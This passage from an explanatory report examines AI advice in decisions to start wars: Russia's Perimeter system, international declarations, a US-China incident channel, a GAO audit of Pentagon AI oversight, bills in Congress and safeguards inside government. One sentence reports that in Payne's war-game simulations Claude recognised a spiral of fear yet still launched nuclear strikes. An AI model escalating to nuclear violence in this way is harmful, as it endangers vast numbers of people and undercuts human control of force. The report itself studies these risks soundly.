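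Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Perimeter, defended it as a protection against false alarms. A leader who doubted a warning could switch the system on and wait, because retaliation would follow even if the warning proved true and he died. Perimeter would then have given him more time to consider, which is one of the four conditions of control. But the officers in the bunker would have had the authority to launch and perhaps no way to distinguish a real attack from faulty sensors and a broken cable.

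The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty. There is no public evidence that the current version uses machine learning.

### Approval is not advice

People gave every order in the operation against the Chinese ship, so a rule requiring human approval would not have stopped it. Keating uses the case to argue that a human in the loop is little protection against bad intelligence, and the same applies to a president who receives a false warning of a nuclear attack.

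Erskine's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* presents recommendations to the Australian government from a project involving more than twenty researchers. One of them, Benjamin Zala of Monash University, would restrict what governments use AI-assisted warnings for, giving priority to tasks such as calculating how to move forces out of danger or checking compliance with arms control agreements. This makes sense because forces moved after a false alarm, such as bombers that have taken off, can return.

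Zala also wants governments to assess the risks of AI in their allies' early-warning work and in conventional weapons that could threaten nuclear forces. For example, the nuclear pledges don't cover a conventional missile attack on a warning satellite, but the satellite's owner might think a nuclear strike was about to follow.

Restricting AI advice could also deprive leaders of useful help. Nicholas Wheeler and Marcus Holmes, also contributors to the project, think AI might help leaders recognise that an opponent is acting out of fear, and that their own actions may have caused it. They explored the idea through thought experiments on the Cuban missile crisis and Able Archer, which can show how such help might work but not how often it would. In Payne's simulations, Claude once described this kind of spiral of fear and still launched nuclear strikes. Wheeler and Holmes also warn that relying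 too much on AI could crowd out the personal contact through which leaders learn to trust each other.

### Rules for other kinds of force

Erskine and Miller find that the debate on international regulation has neglected AI's part in the decision to start a war, which they call a "conspicuous blind spot". The main texts largely support this finding.

The United States launched a Political Declaration on military AI in 2023. Under it, states should test their systems, have senior officials oversee those with serious consequences, and make sure people can switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. American officials said it covered decision-support systems as well as weapons. But its legal provisions focus on humanitarian law, and the final version omits the first draft's sentence on human control of nuclear weapons.

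The sentence reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, which about 60 states endorsed at the 2024 REAIM summit on responsible military AI in Seoul. At the next REAIM summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not.

The UN General Assembly has come closest to addressing AI's role in the decision to go to war. Its resolution 79/239 of December 2024 affirms that international law, including the UN Charter, applies to military AI, so the Charter's ban on using force applies too. According to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*, the draft resolution also mentioned miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict, and asked governments for their views on matters other than autonomous weapons. In response, Erskine sent the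 UN an abridged version of her project's recommendations.

A year later the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on the subject in Geneva. The United States voted against, though it had not opposed the 2024 draft in committee. In November 2026 a UN committee approved a Russian resolution on AI by 79 to 57, but the Russian technology site CNews reports that the resolution expressly excludes military uses.

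Talks on autonomous weapons have produced no binding rules either. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that a conference ended in November with a promise to hold more talks within two years, although about 100 countries had backed regulation.

| Text | Status | Does it reach the decision to start a war? |
|---|---|---|
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Voluntary; more than 50 states, not China or Russia | Indirectly, through oversight and testing of decision support |
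| Seoul Blueprint, 2024 | Voluntary; not endorsed by China | Expressly for nuclear weapons |
| Resolution 79/239, 2024 | Not binding | Yes, through the UN Charter, but with no procedure for leaders to follow |
| A Coruña declaration, 2026 | Voluntary; not signed by the US or China | Only through general principles on military AI |
| Autonomous weapons talks | No agreed rules | Only if a weapon starts the fighting |

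A treaty on AI advice would also be harder to verify than one on weapons, because inspectors can count missiles but could hardly find out whether a minister's briefing began with a chatbot. The UN Charter's limits on the use of force already apply to an attack that software recommended. The missing rules are those on how a government should check its advice before deciding, and each state can write those for itself.

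### A line between Washington and Beijing

After their summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' wording, which matches closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

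Neither published version defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who will be at each end of the line. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thinks both leaders should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command.

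Trump and Xi met again on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, but the two leaders are not known to have settled how the channel will work.

The past use of hotlines gives some reason for optimism. In June 1967, during Israel's war with its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty* by mistake. American carrier aircraft flew towards the fighting, and President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why. But a hotline helps only if the other side is willing to talk. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart.

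A channel between governments could help most after an accident like the one in Deeks's scenario, in which State A's underwater vehicles sink two warships. State A could use it to contact the other side at once. But the channel would not help with bad advice. If a chatbot misread a ship's cargo, neither government would know until somebody caught the error.

### Who checks the Pentagon?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's short-staffed Responsible AI Division on 14 October 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 measures in the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI were unfinished in April. The division also runs a council where different parts of the Pentagon share solutions. The council did not meet from late 2024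 until August 2025, and it has no charter that defines its duties or how often it should meet. Officials in four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that working together could have eased, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten selected projects are too few to say much about the rest, and some were at an early stage. The principles come from a 2021 memo, and Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said they were not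 rules. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to write a charter and address the staff shortage, but had not carried them out by 22 October, only eight days after the report appeared.

These projects mostly help soldiers find targets, process surveillance and make tactical decisions. The audit is therefore evidence of weak oversight of military AI in general, and it does not cover the CIA, which is outside the Pentagon.

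The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Emil Michael told senators in May that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. One of his examples was Golden Dome, a planned missile shield with an autonomous element. Its interceptors in space might destroy a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch. People would have almost no time to work out whether the missile was part of an attack or a test, and shooting down a test missile over China could itself be a resort to force.

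Congress has several proposals before it:

- Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban weapons that kill without human authorisation and prohibit AI in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to Newsmax's *Sen. Slotkin Introduces Bill Limiting Pentagon AI Use* (2026).
- Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, as reported by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.
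- The House defence bill would create a programme to record and fix AI faults across the Pentagon. MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup* notes that the same bill would speed up the approval of new models.

A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In October, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, was still urging Congress to put strong safeguards in the final defence act. None of these proposals is known to have become law.

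Slotkin's nuclear ban could have very different effects depending on how lawyers read "decisions". If the word covers only the order to launch, the ban adds little to existing policy. If it also covers the warnings that inform the order, the ban would apply to AI advice too, but it might deprive the president of software that could expose a false alarm. The House programme may be more useful, because nobody can learn from an error like the one about the Chinese ship unless an agency records it.

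### Safeguards inside a government

A government can check the advice it receives without waiting for a treaty or a new law. Each measure below deals with a different failure, and most take time.

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled AI content and traceable sources | Officials don't know that software produced a claim, or count it twice | Risk of exposing secret sources |
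| Independent review | A confident error goes unchallenged | Hours to months of delay |
| Experts in the loop | The system lacks context | Scarce specialists with security clearance |
| Training against groupthink | Advisers keep their doubts to themselves | Senior officials' time |
| Minimum governance standards | Nobody tests or monitors a system | Slower adoption |
| Limits on automatic response | Machines escalate before anyone decides | Slower defence |
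| Exercises without AI | People lose the ability to check the software | Staff time |

A label such as "drafted with a chatbot, manifest not checked" might have kept American aircraft on the ground. But labels can also make people too sceptical. In a 2024 study by Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, almost 5,000 people in Britain and the United States rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled AI-generated, even if the headlines were true or written by people. This was largely because participants assumed that AI had written the whole thing without supervision. A useful label should therefore describe exactly what the software did, such as translating an intercept or counting lorries.

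Making sources traceable could endanger spies, whose lives may depend on how few people know their names. An agency could give each source and model a code number and keep the names in a restricted file. The prime minister's staff would then see that three reports all relied on source 417 without learning who that was.

**Independent review.** In 2007 Israel gave the United States evidence that Syria was building a nuclear reactor at al Kibar. The CIA had a separate team look for other explanations, and the team found none convincing. American intelligence agencies reported high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they could not find the other facilities such a programme would need. President Bush cited that doubt when he declined to bomb the site. Israel destroyed it in September. The assessment showed Bush which part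 of the case was unproven, but it did not settle what to do. It took months, and the governments could wait because the reactor was not yet running.

Review has limits even when it works well. Take the hypothetical warning system whose alarms were right 4.5 per cent of the time, with 95 true alarms and 1,998 false ones. Suppose reviewers reject 90 per cent of the false alarms but also, wrongly, 5 per cent of the true ones. The chance that a surviving alarm is right becomes

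(95 × 0.95) ÷ (95 × 0.95 + 1,998 × 0.10) ≈ 0.31

That is a large improvement, but more than two-thirds of the remaining alarms would still be false. Leaders can also ignore reviewers. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence created a unit to argue against the prevailing view. In the weeks before Hamas's attack of October 2023, the unit's head reportedly warned that Hamas might soon start a fight, but the warnings had no effect.

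Software can do part of the checking. Keating reports that after the strike on the school in Minab, Palantir upgraded Maven to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. No one has publicly tested whether this catches outdated data.

**Experts in the loop.** Jenny Davis argues that human expertise becomes more important as states adopt AI, and that a human in the loop should be an expert. For example, a specialist on a neighbouring army might know that its lorries always move in the second week of May, so the movement alone need not mean an attack is coming. But the evidence for relying on experts is mixed. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared about 28,000 predictions by 284 specialists with what happened, and found that simple statistical rules did better than most of the specialists. It is probably wiser to ask experts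 what a forecast has left out than to ask for their own probability estimate.

**Training against groupthink.** Groupthink is the tendency of a close-knit group to suppress doubts in order to agree. Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends training officials to resist it, since a machine's recommendation may give a group one more reason to stop arguing. Nobody has tested such training on a cabinet deciding whether to go to war. The closest evidence comes from forecasting tournaments on world politics, in which Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training in probability and common biases made people 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. However, those people did not have to contradict a prime minister, as cabinet members might.

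Osonde Osoba, a researcher at LinkedIn, has proposed a minimum standard of governance for military AI. Such a standard might require, as Deeks suggests, that defence ministries write contracts that let them see a supplier's data, training methods and known limits. It could also require a second supplier, or name a body to answer for the system, as Sienknecht proposes. Judging by the Pentagon projects that GAO surveyed, compliance depends on making the standard compulsory. The standard would conflict with Hegseth's wish to have new models in service within 30 days.

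**Limits on automatic response.** Deeks wants leaders to state clearly when the armed forces may delegate the use of force to a machine. She would be reluctant to replace people with a system unless it is more accurate than they are, because an adversary may forgive a human's error more readily than a machine's. She also recommends that close allies test their systems against one another.

A 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a partial precedent for agreed limits. Their warships had been harassing and sometimes colliding with each other, and the agreement required ships to keep clear and forbade simulated attacks. Dangerous incidents became less common, although relations were also improving at the time. The agreement relied on captains who could understand and obey it, so engineers would have to write similar rules into the software of uncrewed vessels.

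**Exercises without AI.** Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades and offer the best evidence on which skills fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. Most could still handle the aircraft well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. Analysts who rely on software may likewise still write clear reports but be slower to notice that the evidence is wrong.

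The study did not test whether practice would restore the pilots' skills. A ministry could test this with its own analysts by having one group train regularly without the software and another group not, then giving both the same past crisis with the names changed. It would need to plant a false document in the file and count how many people in each group found it.
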